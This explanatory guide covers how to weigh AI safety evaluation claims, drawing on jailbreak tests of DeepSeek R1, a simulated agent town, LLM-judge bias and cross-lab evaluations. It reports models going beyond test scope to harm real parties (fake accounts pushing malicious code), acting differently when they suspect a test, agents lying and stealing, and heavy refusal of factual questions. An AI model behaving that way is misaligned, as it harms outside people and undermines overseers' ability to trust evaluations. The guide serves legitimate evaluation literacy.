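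Anthropic gave unusually full counts after its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing data for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious. These counts show how large the search was and where it could have failed, since Claude never reviewed the other 98%. The fourth incident is also a good argument for outside access, because Anthropic found it only when it had to hand over its records.

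Developers can also leave out comparison models. If a rival appears in a developer's table of coding scores but not in its table of deception rates, the developer may have omitted the rival because it did better. Or the deception test may have needed access to the model's private reasoning, which the rival's maker doesn't provide. Readers can often tell which explanation is right by looking for the missing score in the rival's own system card or on a public leaderboard, as long as the test was the same.

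The tested model's name is worth checking. As with Llama 4, a model labelled "experimental", "preview" or "internal" may differ from the one customers get.

Readers should check whether an outside evaluator's report includes a statement about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. If an evaluator worked with confidential material and its report contains no such statement, readers should assume that the developer had some say over the text.

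When the public documents don't settle the matter, it is worth emailing the researchers to ask how many versions they ran and whether anyone had to approve the paper. Those who kept a log can answer in a sentence. If they don't reply, that proves nothing, since researchers ignore emails for many reasons. But a clear answer such as "we tried six prompts and the other five are in the appendix" rules out the most common kind of selection.

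## Check whether the test supports the headline

A publisher that hides nothing can still claim more than its test showed. Headlines leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a result, so it is worth going back to the original report with these questions, in this order:

1. What exactly did the researchers count?
2. Out of how many?
3. Compared with what?
4. On which version of the model, and with which settings?
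5. Who or what did the scoring?
6. How far does the headline go beyond the result?

### Fifty out of fifty

On 31 January 2025, Cisco reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Researchers from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought, did the work with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They ran a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The program found one for every request, so R1's attack success rate was 100%.

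Cisco counted successful requests, not successful attempts, so a request on which the program failed nine times and succeeded on the tenth still counted as a success. Cisco doesn't say how many attempts the program made. Some press coverage missed this distinction. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* said that all of the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* said that R1 had complied on "all 50 attempts". Both descriptions imply that R1 complied with every request on the first attempt, which is a stronger claim than Cisco made.

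Fifty requests may sound like too few, but the sample size is not the weak point. If the program could jailbreak R1 on a share p of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes out of 50 would be p^50. That chance falls below 5% when p is less than

0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942.

If all 50 tests go the same way, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of that result is at least 94%. As a shortcut, when n tests all go the same way, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 tests. By the same calculation, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still misbehave up to 14% of the time.

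The 94% applies only when this program attacks R1 with requests like those in HarmBench. It doesn't measure how often R1 would help someone who asked a harmful question directly.

### What R1 was compared with

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance". It charted the other models' scores, and most of them appear in the press coverage.

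| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between Claude and Llama. The Claude figure comes from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist.

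Llama's partial resistance consisted of refusing two requests, while R1 refused none. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, both refusals would come from Llama a quarter of the time, so the test can't distinguish them. It does distinguish R1 from GPT-4o, since all seven refusals would come from GPT-4o less than 1% of the time if those two were equally easy to jailbreak, but the difference is modest. The large gap is between these three models and the two at the bottom of the table. "Two models resist most attacks, and three resist almost none" would have been a fair headline, although it would have attracted less attention in a week when DeepSeek was getting so much coverage.

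Three days later, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit FAR.AI, drew almost the opposite lesson from a different test. They asked whether any of the models was safe, while Cisco had asked which was worst. In *Illusory Safety*, they concluded that R1's safeguards were easy to remove, as were those of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects AI systems, and used a similar method to test R1. Its post recommends that businesses use "third-party guardrails". Cisco's commercial interest shows more in what it chose to emphasise than in the count, since Llama's 96% would have supported the same sales pitch.

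The academic paper *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) soon repeated Cisco's 100% figure in its introduction, along with Cisco's word "alarming", as a reason for doing more research. Both mentions of the figure come from the same test, so the second is not independent evidence.

### Versions, settings and later tests

Cisco ran the models at temperature 0, which makes their answers as repeatable as possible. This is sensible for a test, but chatbot users usually get a more random setting. Cisco also credits "guardrails" for o1's resistance without saying whether these were part of the model or a separate filter around it. This matters to a buyer because a company that downloads R1 gets the bare model and can add its own filter, while someone who uses a developer's website gets whatever filters the developer has installed.

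The same problem affects an academic comparison from that month. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But the researchers tested a pre-release version of o3-mini with an extra safeguard, and they didn't know whether OpenAI would keep that safeguard in the public release.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer version of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally, so the DeepSeek result doesn't reflect any filters on the company's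 own service. CAISI isn't neutral either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary said "American AI dominates" when announcing the results.

These results support Cisco's basic finding that R1 was easy to misuse. They also show how much the choice of comparison models matters, because the American models CAISI tested were mostly newer than Cisco's and included neither Llama 3.1 nor GPT-4o.

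The choice of requests can matter just as much. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested related DeepSeek models on new harmful requests, 20 in each of six categories. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 31% overall, but 75% in one category and 0% in another, so a test with fewer categories could have produced a very different headline. Under jailbreaks, the same model scored 67% and its successor, V3.1, scored 34%.

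Cisco has since become more careful about such numbers. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on models from American developers, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that success rates from single-message attacks may not be a sufficient basis for security decisions. The models ranked differently when an attacker could continue the conversation, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported. For one model, the attack success rate was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. A rate published without its settings could therefore be far from what a customer would see.

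### Ten agents, fifteen days, one run

Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, released the method for a study in which it put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town. In four of them, every agent ran on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents could vote, trade credits and publish articles. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade all three.

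Fortune covered the experiment in May 2026 under a headline that begins *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* and adds that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days" (Angelo, 2026). According to the article, there were zero crimes in Claude's town, 2 in GPT-5-mini's, 183 in Grok's and 683 in Gemini's.

The company ran each version of the town "several times" and published the figures from one representative run of each, although Angelo writes that it ran five simulations. The headline therefore rests on one run per model. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten separate tests, because one punch provokes another, and the experiment was designed to study that influence. Akkil and colleagues say that the other runs went broadly the same way, which is reassuring, but "several" could mean three or ten. Fortune's headline also ranks the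 models, although Akkil and colleagues say that they make no statistical claims about the ranking.

Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models to save money, including a version of Grok without reasoning. They warn that each developer's best model might behave differently. A headline that uses only the names "Claude" and "Grok" doesn't distinguish the models in the study from the developers' best ones.

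Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the published prompt listed punching and intimidating other agents among the ways to do so, just before warning that physical violence was criminal. The prompt for the town's conflict mediator told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". The experiment therefore partly measured how a model responds to contradictory instructions. Every town had the same prompts, so they can't by themselves explain the differences between towns, but they make the count of 683 crimes a poor guide to how agents would behave in an office. ThePrint reported that two of the agents fell in love, but the prompt had told every agent to hug, kiss and flirt.

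Lying didn't count as a crime in these totals. When Akkil and colleagues checked for it separately, they confirmed 18 lies in Claude's town, more than in any other, mostly from agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. The headline "Claude is the most dishonest" would still be no better than Fortune's, because Claude's agents all survived for 15 days and Grok's for only about four, so the rates were 1.2 confirmed lies a day for Claude and 1 a day for Grok. The same lie told to five other agents also counted as five.

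The account that differed most from the result appeared in a database of AI incidents. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) includes an AI-generated explanation that the experiment "demonstrates real realized harm", although the arson was simulated and no real building burned.

### Spin

People who study medical papers call conclusions that are stronger than the results "spin". Spin doesn't require false numbers or dishonest researchers. The industry-funded animal studies of statins may be an example, since their conclusions were more favourable than their measurements.

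The easiest way to spot spin is to read the results table before the summary, because it is much harder to judge the table independently after reading the summary. A reader can write one sentence that the table supports, including the count and the comparison, and then compare it with the publisher's sentence.

Emergence AI's web summary, *Emergence World*, reports that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The paper's table for that town lists two Claude agents and 3 violations in 8,168 actions, all committed by one of the two. That agent threatened a Gemini agent that had twice burned down its home, then stole from it twice. A sentence based on the table would be "one of two Claude agents retaliated against an arsonist". The company's version is loosely true, but most readers would picture a general decline in behaviour.

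The summary and the paper also differ on monitoring. In the summary, Emergence AI says that agent societies collapse so suddenly that monitoring them and stepping in may be too slow. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues say that the towns diverged within the first week, which makes early warning a realistic goal. Emergence AI ends the summary by calling for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning limits on agents that engineers can prove will hold. This may be good advice, but the experiment didn't compare towns with and without such limits, so the results can't support it.

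Totals that differ between documents are another reason to look closely. The mixed town has 352 crimes in the summary but 237 in the paper. A third figure, 600, comes from an AI model that also counted attempts and agents' mentions of earlier crimes.

Cisco's post has a different kind of spin, a claim about causes. It says the findings suggest that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". But Cisco compared finished models, not training methods, and Llama did almost as badly without DeepSeek's methods. A fairer test would compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this and found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe, which partly supports Cisco's suggestion. But it also notes that R1 hadn't had extensive safety training. The cause may instead be that DeepSeek put little effort into safety,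 in which case a cheap model could be as safe as any other if its developer did the safety work.

### When another AI model does the scoring

People can't read every transcript when a test produces tens of thousands, so researchers often have a language model score them. The choice of scorer can change the result for the same transcripts. Suppose the model being tested deceives its user in 50 of 1,000 transcripts. A lenient scorer catches 30 of these and flags no honest ones, so the published rate is 3%. A strict scorer catches all 50 but also flags 5% of the honest transcripts, so the published rate is 9.8%. A developer would prefer the lenient scorer, a company selling monitoring software would prefer the strict one, and each could defend its choice.

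Scorers can also favour particular models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own texts higher than other texts that people considered equally good. Models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own writing to some extent, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own texts.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation. The models they studied gave higher scores than people did to texts with low perplexity, meaning texts whose words the model can easily predict, whether or not the model had written them. If they are right, a company can't avoid the bias just by keeping a model from scoring its own text, because an earlier model from the same company may also predict text in the same style easily.

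A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better, which *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examines. Or it might choose badly on questions it doesn't understand. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated such bad choices from real favouritism. They took questions that a model had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often it preferred that one. Only the difference between the two rates counts as favouritism.

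On one set of tasks, Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. On a reading test, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33.5% to slightly below zero. Overall, only 51% of the earlier examples of favouritism remained statistically significant. The bias is real for some models but smaller than the first studies suggested.

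All these studies asked models which answer was better, so they don't settle whether a model also overlooks misconduct by related models. Still, readers may reasonably wonder about this when a company uses one of its models to score another. The company could remove that doubt cheaply by having a rival's model score a sample.

Akkil and colleagues show why someone should check the scorer's work as well. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for deception in all five towns, including the one run by a newer Gemini model, and they admit that this may have biased the count in Gemini's favour. The scorer flagged 81 actions, which the researchers then checked against the towns' records. They confirmed 39 as ordinary deception. Another 11 belonged to experiments the agents had announced, 14 were false alarms and 17 were impossible to check. Some of the false alarms were true reports of theft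 that the scorer had labelled as lies. Without the check, the count for the mixed town would have been 28 deceptions instead of 12.

### How often reports answer these questions

Researchers have proposed standard forms that would save readers much of this work. *Audit Cards* asks evaluators to report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also asks them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the test's limits.

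The researchers who proposed the cards scored 20 reports on advanced models, published from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered briefly and 2 if it was covered fully. The average was 0.86. Reports usually explained what the evaluators had tested (1.25 on average) but gave little detail on access (0.35). Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. DeepSeek's own report on R1 averaged 0.22, the joint lowest, so readers had little from DeepSeek to compare with accounts of the model's safety from outsiders such as Cisco.

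Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that gathers published results and flags missing information. For each score, it looks for the basic settings someone would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature and maximum answer length. For agents, it also looks for the surrounding software, the test plan and the limits on the agent's work. Other fields cover what the benchmark measures, who reported the score and whether other reports of it agree.

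The tool covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores, and no agent score came with the plan and limits. Developers and outsiders had both reported scores for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Developers may have supplied slightly more than this, because the tool takes many scores from leaderboards and existing databases and could miss a setting that appears only in the text of a system card.

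Missing settings matter more because organisations often get different scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where the tool could compare scores from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold.

Some evaluators already give readers the details they need to check a headline. In a 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST explains under its chart of hijacked agents that each bar shows the best of 31 public attacks, and that it chose the attacks using a separate set of tasks before the real test. This prevents a lucky attack from inflating the result. The chart also has error bars. Before testing DeepSeek V4, NIST reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to make sure a poor result wouldn't simply mean it had set the model up wrongly.

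## Look for confirmation from someone with a different interest

NIST reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Because NIST had little to gain from confirming a Chinese developer's claim, its result is better evidence for that score than the same result from one of DeepSeek's business partners would have been.

Suppose developers make 200 claims about their models, half of them true. A friendly partner checks them all and confirms 95 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so 61% of the claims it confirms are true. A rival looking for faults confirms only 70 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, so 88% of the claims it confirms are true.

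Unlike confirmation, criticism should carry more weight with a reader when it comes from a partner than from a rival. Of the 120 claims the rival rejects, 25% are true, compared with 11% of the 45 the partner rejects.

Competitors don't always have opposed interests. Moody's and S&P, for instance, wanted business from the same banks. Two AI developers might both gain from convincing governments that the industry can test itself. Readers should ask whether the party confirming a particular result would have gained from disputing it.

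### Studies that share a weakness

Two studies that share a funder, data or test questions can be wrong in the same way. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, everyone who uses the benchmark gets the wrong score, however carefully they run it.

The value of extra studies depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If n studies have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

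n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.9, two studies are worth 1.05 independent ones, and five are worth only 1.09. With a correlation of 0.2, five are worth almost 2.8.

Readers can rarely measure the correlation, but they can check whether two studies used the same questions, scoring model or funding source. They should also check that the second is a separate study rather than a paper that cites the first.

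### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) described its tests of Claude in detail. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

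| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Obeying the developer over the user, resisting jailbreaks, making things up, scheming | Helping with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Best result for the rival | Claude slightly beat o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them | o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
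| Worst result for the rival | Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of factual accuracy | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude to help with requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks |

The results that favoured a rival are the most believable. Anthropic had no commercial reason to report that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4. OpenAI's praise for Claude needs qualifying, because people had written the conversations in that test to trip up OpenAI's models, and Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for.

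OpenAI also corrected an error that made its competitor look worse. In one jailbreak test, it put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations, and Claude scored slightly below o3. OpenAI's researchers read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic scorer. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities without appearing to discriminate. The scorer passed Sonnet 4, which bluntly refused, but failed Opus 4, which advised the landlord to judge every applicant on the same lawful criteria, such as credit history.

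OpenAI's interest is easier to see in how it described the tests of factual accuracy. The Claude models made few false statements because they often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and gave more right and wrong answers. In one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and Claude. For example, if each model gets half its answers right, and Claude answers 30 questions out of 100 while o3 answers them all, Claude gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers and o3 gives 50 of each. OpenAI said that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness and recommended "specific attention" to them. Anthropic could have used the same results to advertise Claude's caution.

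Anthropic's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse suited Anthropic, but OpenAI's results support it. OpenAI found those two models easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models or Claude, and said Anthropic's findings broadly matched work it was already doing to reduce such content. Two companies with opposite interests used different tests and reached similar conclusions, so readers can be fairly confident in this finding.

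The results don't show how the products behaved for ordinary users. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because they would have interfered with the tests. For a customer, a filter might have blocked an answer that the model itself would give.

The exercise also couldn't fairly rank the models. OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface and said it knew its own models much better. It ran 13 scheming scenarios 100 times on each model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. But its researchers had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller models, so OpenAI's models might have done better than Claude on scenarios chosen another way.

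Anthropic's set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and Claude models did much of the scoring. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out a stronger model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing software.

Each company could still learn how its models behaved in situations its own staff hadn't thought to test. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour. To find out why a model misbehaved, a rival would need its developer's training data or internal records, and neither company announced that it had given these to the other.

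There seems to have been no second exchange. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists none among its articles up to July 2026. That month, Lynch and colleagues published a study that tested several developers' models and had a co-author from the UK AI Security Institute, but the testing wasn't reciprocal.

Commercial rivalry makes such exchanges hard to repeat. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reported that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI considered such work increasingly important. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

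### A developer and a government test the same model

Governments can test models without selling a competing product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, often tests models before release.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security. In December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

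Both findings concern suspicion that the model stated, and both suggest that Mythos 5.2 often notices tests. But AISI reported how often the model said it might be in a test, while Anthropic reported that it voiced suspicion more often than other Claude models, which could mean 10% against 5% or 90% against 80%.

The two organisations may also have counted different things. Suppose a model raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96 of 100 runs, decides it probably is in 40, and says so in its final answer in 10. A researcher could report any of these as the rate of suspicion. AISI's 96% covers runs in which the model merely considered the possibility, so it doesn't mean the model was convinced 96% of the time. The tests and the version of the model may also have differed.

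A third measure is whether a model can recognise a test when asked to. In earlier work, AISI found that models could reliably tell its alignment tests from records of ordinary use when prompted. A model might have this ability but seldom mention that it is being tested, or it might constantly raise the possibility and often guess wrong.

Anthropic's finding went against its interest, because it makes the low rates of misbehaviour the company reports less convincing. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's result supports the general conclusion, but the 96% doesn't confirm any of Anthropic's numbers.

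If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a developer, a rival and a government could all test it and get the same misleadingly good result. Confirmation from testers with different interests wouldn't help, because they would share the same source of error.

The problem had already occurred with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In a test of its hacking ability, AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

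Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on the same day in October 2026. Anthropic would have preferred to blame the test, while AISI, which had run the test, would have preferred to blame the model. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they examined, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected the evaluation.

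*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, which is more convincing from AISI than it would have been from Anthropic.

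AISI faces some pressure too, because it needs developers to let it test models early. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. If developers can choose which models a government tests, some of their claims will have no official check.

### Independent findings need checking too

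Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on questions from voters, on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) reports that one in three answers from Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

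The average describes none of the chatbots well. If each one got the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so a voter's risk depended heavily on which chatbot they used.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's interface for software developers. The non-profit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

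Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because voters mostly use the website or the app. But it would have to explain a very large difference. Suppose half of Claude's answers came through the developer interface, and the website's error rate was 10%, the same as ChatGPT's. The developer interface's error rate would then have to be about 57% for the total to reach one in three. The objection fails if the website results were comparable.

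Each side has some reason to defend its position. Anthropic wants people to trust Claude, and the non-profit doesn't want to withdraw a widely reported finding. The best way to settle this is to publish the website answers separately, with their dates, so outsiders can check them against official voting information. Rerunning the questions now wouldn't be enough, because companies may have changed their chatbots since October. Microsoft, for instance, said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

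NPR also tested five chatbots itself, and four of them gave it lists of candidates to vote for. This doesn't confirm the error rates, even though NPR reported both tests in the same article, because it measured something else. To confirm them, a second team would also have to ask about voting logistics.

### Why so few findings get a second test

Researchers often can't repeat a test because the model has changed or is no longer available. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its comparison with Claude. A developer may keep an old model available for some time but still change the filters and software around it.

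Replication also takes money and time. OpenAI's scheming test needed 1,300 runs per model, or 7,800 for all six models. At $2 a run, that would cost $15,600, which is little for OpenAI but a lot for a doctoral student. Checking a tenth of the transcripts, at five minutes each, would take 65 hours.

Even an inexpensive test is hard to repeat if its prompts and settings aren't published. An outsider who writes new prompts and gets a different result can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the new prompts were easier. Epoch AI could test o3 on FrontierMath itself, but the model and settings differed from OpenAI's, so it was unclear why o3 scored lower than OpenAI had reported. Some of Anthropic's tests also relied on writing the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI's public interface didn't allow.

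Terms of use are another barrier. A researcher who can afford a test and has all the prompts may still lose their account for running it. For example, someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to send the same requests as someone who wants to make one.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more day to day, because a suspension can end a project in minutes without a court case.

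Critics can object that criminals would call themselves researchers. Developers could reduce this risk by judging people on what they do, such as whether they report a flaw privately and avoid taking other users' data. They could also have an independent body review disputed suspensions, so that the company whose model failed the test wouldn't have the final say.

Legal protection for this kind of research has made limited progress. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt it from the law against bypassing digital locks. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. Stanford HAI's 2025 review found that developers hadn't fully made up for the missing legal protection, so researchers have had to depend largely on each company's voluntary promises.

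### Ranking confirmations

The table ranks confirmations from weakest to strongest. A new test ranks above an opposed interest because flawed test design is more likely than invented numbers to make a behavioural finding misleading. A reader who suspects that a publisher misreported its results might reasonably rank a rival's rerun higher. A careless new test can also be weaker evidence than a careful repeat of the old one.

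| Rank | Who confirms the finding, and how | Example | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | The same firm repeats its own test | Gray Swan runs each scenario variant five times | This reduces the effect of luck, but the firm repeats any bias or mistake in the test |
| 2 | Other researchers share its funder, data or questions | Two teams use the same benchmark and the same scorer | They may catch careless errors, but they inherit any flaw in what they share |
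| 3 | A disinterested outsider repeats the test | College engineers recheck auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat | The outsider has no reason to protect the publisher, but the test may still measure the wrong thing |
| 4 | Someone with an opposed interest repeats the test | NIST reproduces one of DeepSeek's scores | The checker would have gained from finding an error and didn't find one |
| 5 | A disinterested outsider runs a new test | AISI looks for suspicion of testing in Mythos 5.2 | The finding no longer depends on one set of prompts or one definition |
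| 6 | Someone with an opposed interest runs a new test but keeps the data private | OpenAI finds that Claude is good at keeping to a developer's instructions | Neither favouritism nor a shared test easily explains the agreement, but readers must trust the scoring |
| 7 (strongest) | Someone with an opposed interest runs a new test and publishes the data | Anthropic comes close with its finding that o3 is well aligned, because it released test materials | Anyone can look for mistakes, including people who dislike both companies |

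## Turn the answers into a weight

After making these checks, a reader still has to decide how much to believe the claim. Researchers who review medical evidence disagree about whether to consider who funded a study or only its quality when making that decision.

### Whether the funder should still count

Cochrane's reviewers use a checklist called the risk of bias tool to judge trials. In 2013 it covered six sources of bias, such as poor blinding, and reviewers rated a trial's risk from each as low, unclear or high. That year two researchers wrote opposing Cochrane editorials on whether to add funding to the list.

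Lisa Bero argued for adding funding to the list because bias is a systematic error, and industry-funded trials systematically favour the sponsor's product. The items already on the list didn't capture this effect. Bero said opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every way a sponsor affects a trial and measure each one perfectly. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a collection of published comments on the tool, includes a similar argument from other researchers about conflicts of interest.

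Sterne (2013) made the case against in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, agreeing that conflicts of interest were a huge problem but seeing little evidence that companies run worse trials. Sterne thought the main problems were the results companies didn't publish and the treatments they chose for comparison. Missing results distort the combined record, not the trials that were published. For example, *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the maker of the flu drug Tamiflu left 60% of the patient data from its main placebo-controlled trials unpublished.

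Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial that Merck funded, patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. The published article suggested this was because naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart problems, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The published results had included the fivefold difference, so marking the trial as biased could have led readers to ignore evidence of the danger.

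But the example also supports Bero's argument. All 13 main authors worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, which gave readers good reason to doubt the comforting explanation, even though the count of heart attacks was sound.

The statistics don't settle the dispute either. Hughes and colleagues examined 1,532 trials from three leading medical journals and found that the industry-funded ones were more often blinded and more likely to have posted their results in a public registry (78% against 41%). They concluded that readers should judge a trial by its rigour, not its funder. But 82% of the industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 54% of the others. The researchers had no data on unpublished trials, so they couldn't tell how much of this gap arose because failed trials went unpublished.

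Cochrane has since revised the tool, and *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists five sources of bias, none of which is funding. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging reviews of many trials, has an item on whether the reviewers reported who funded each trial. Most reviews fail that item, according to *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*.

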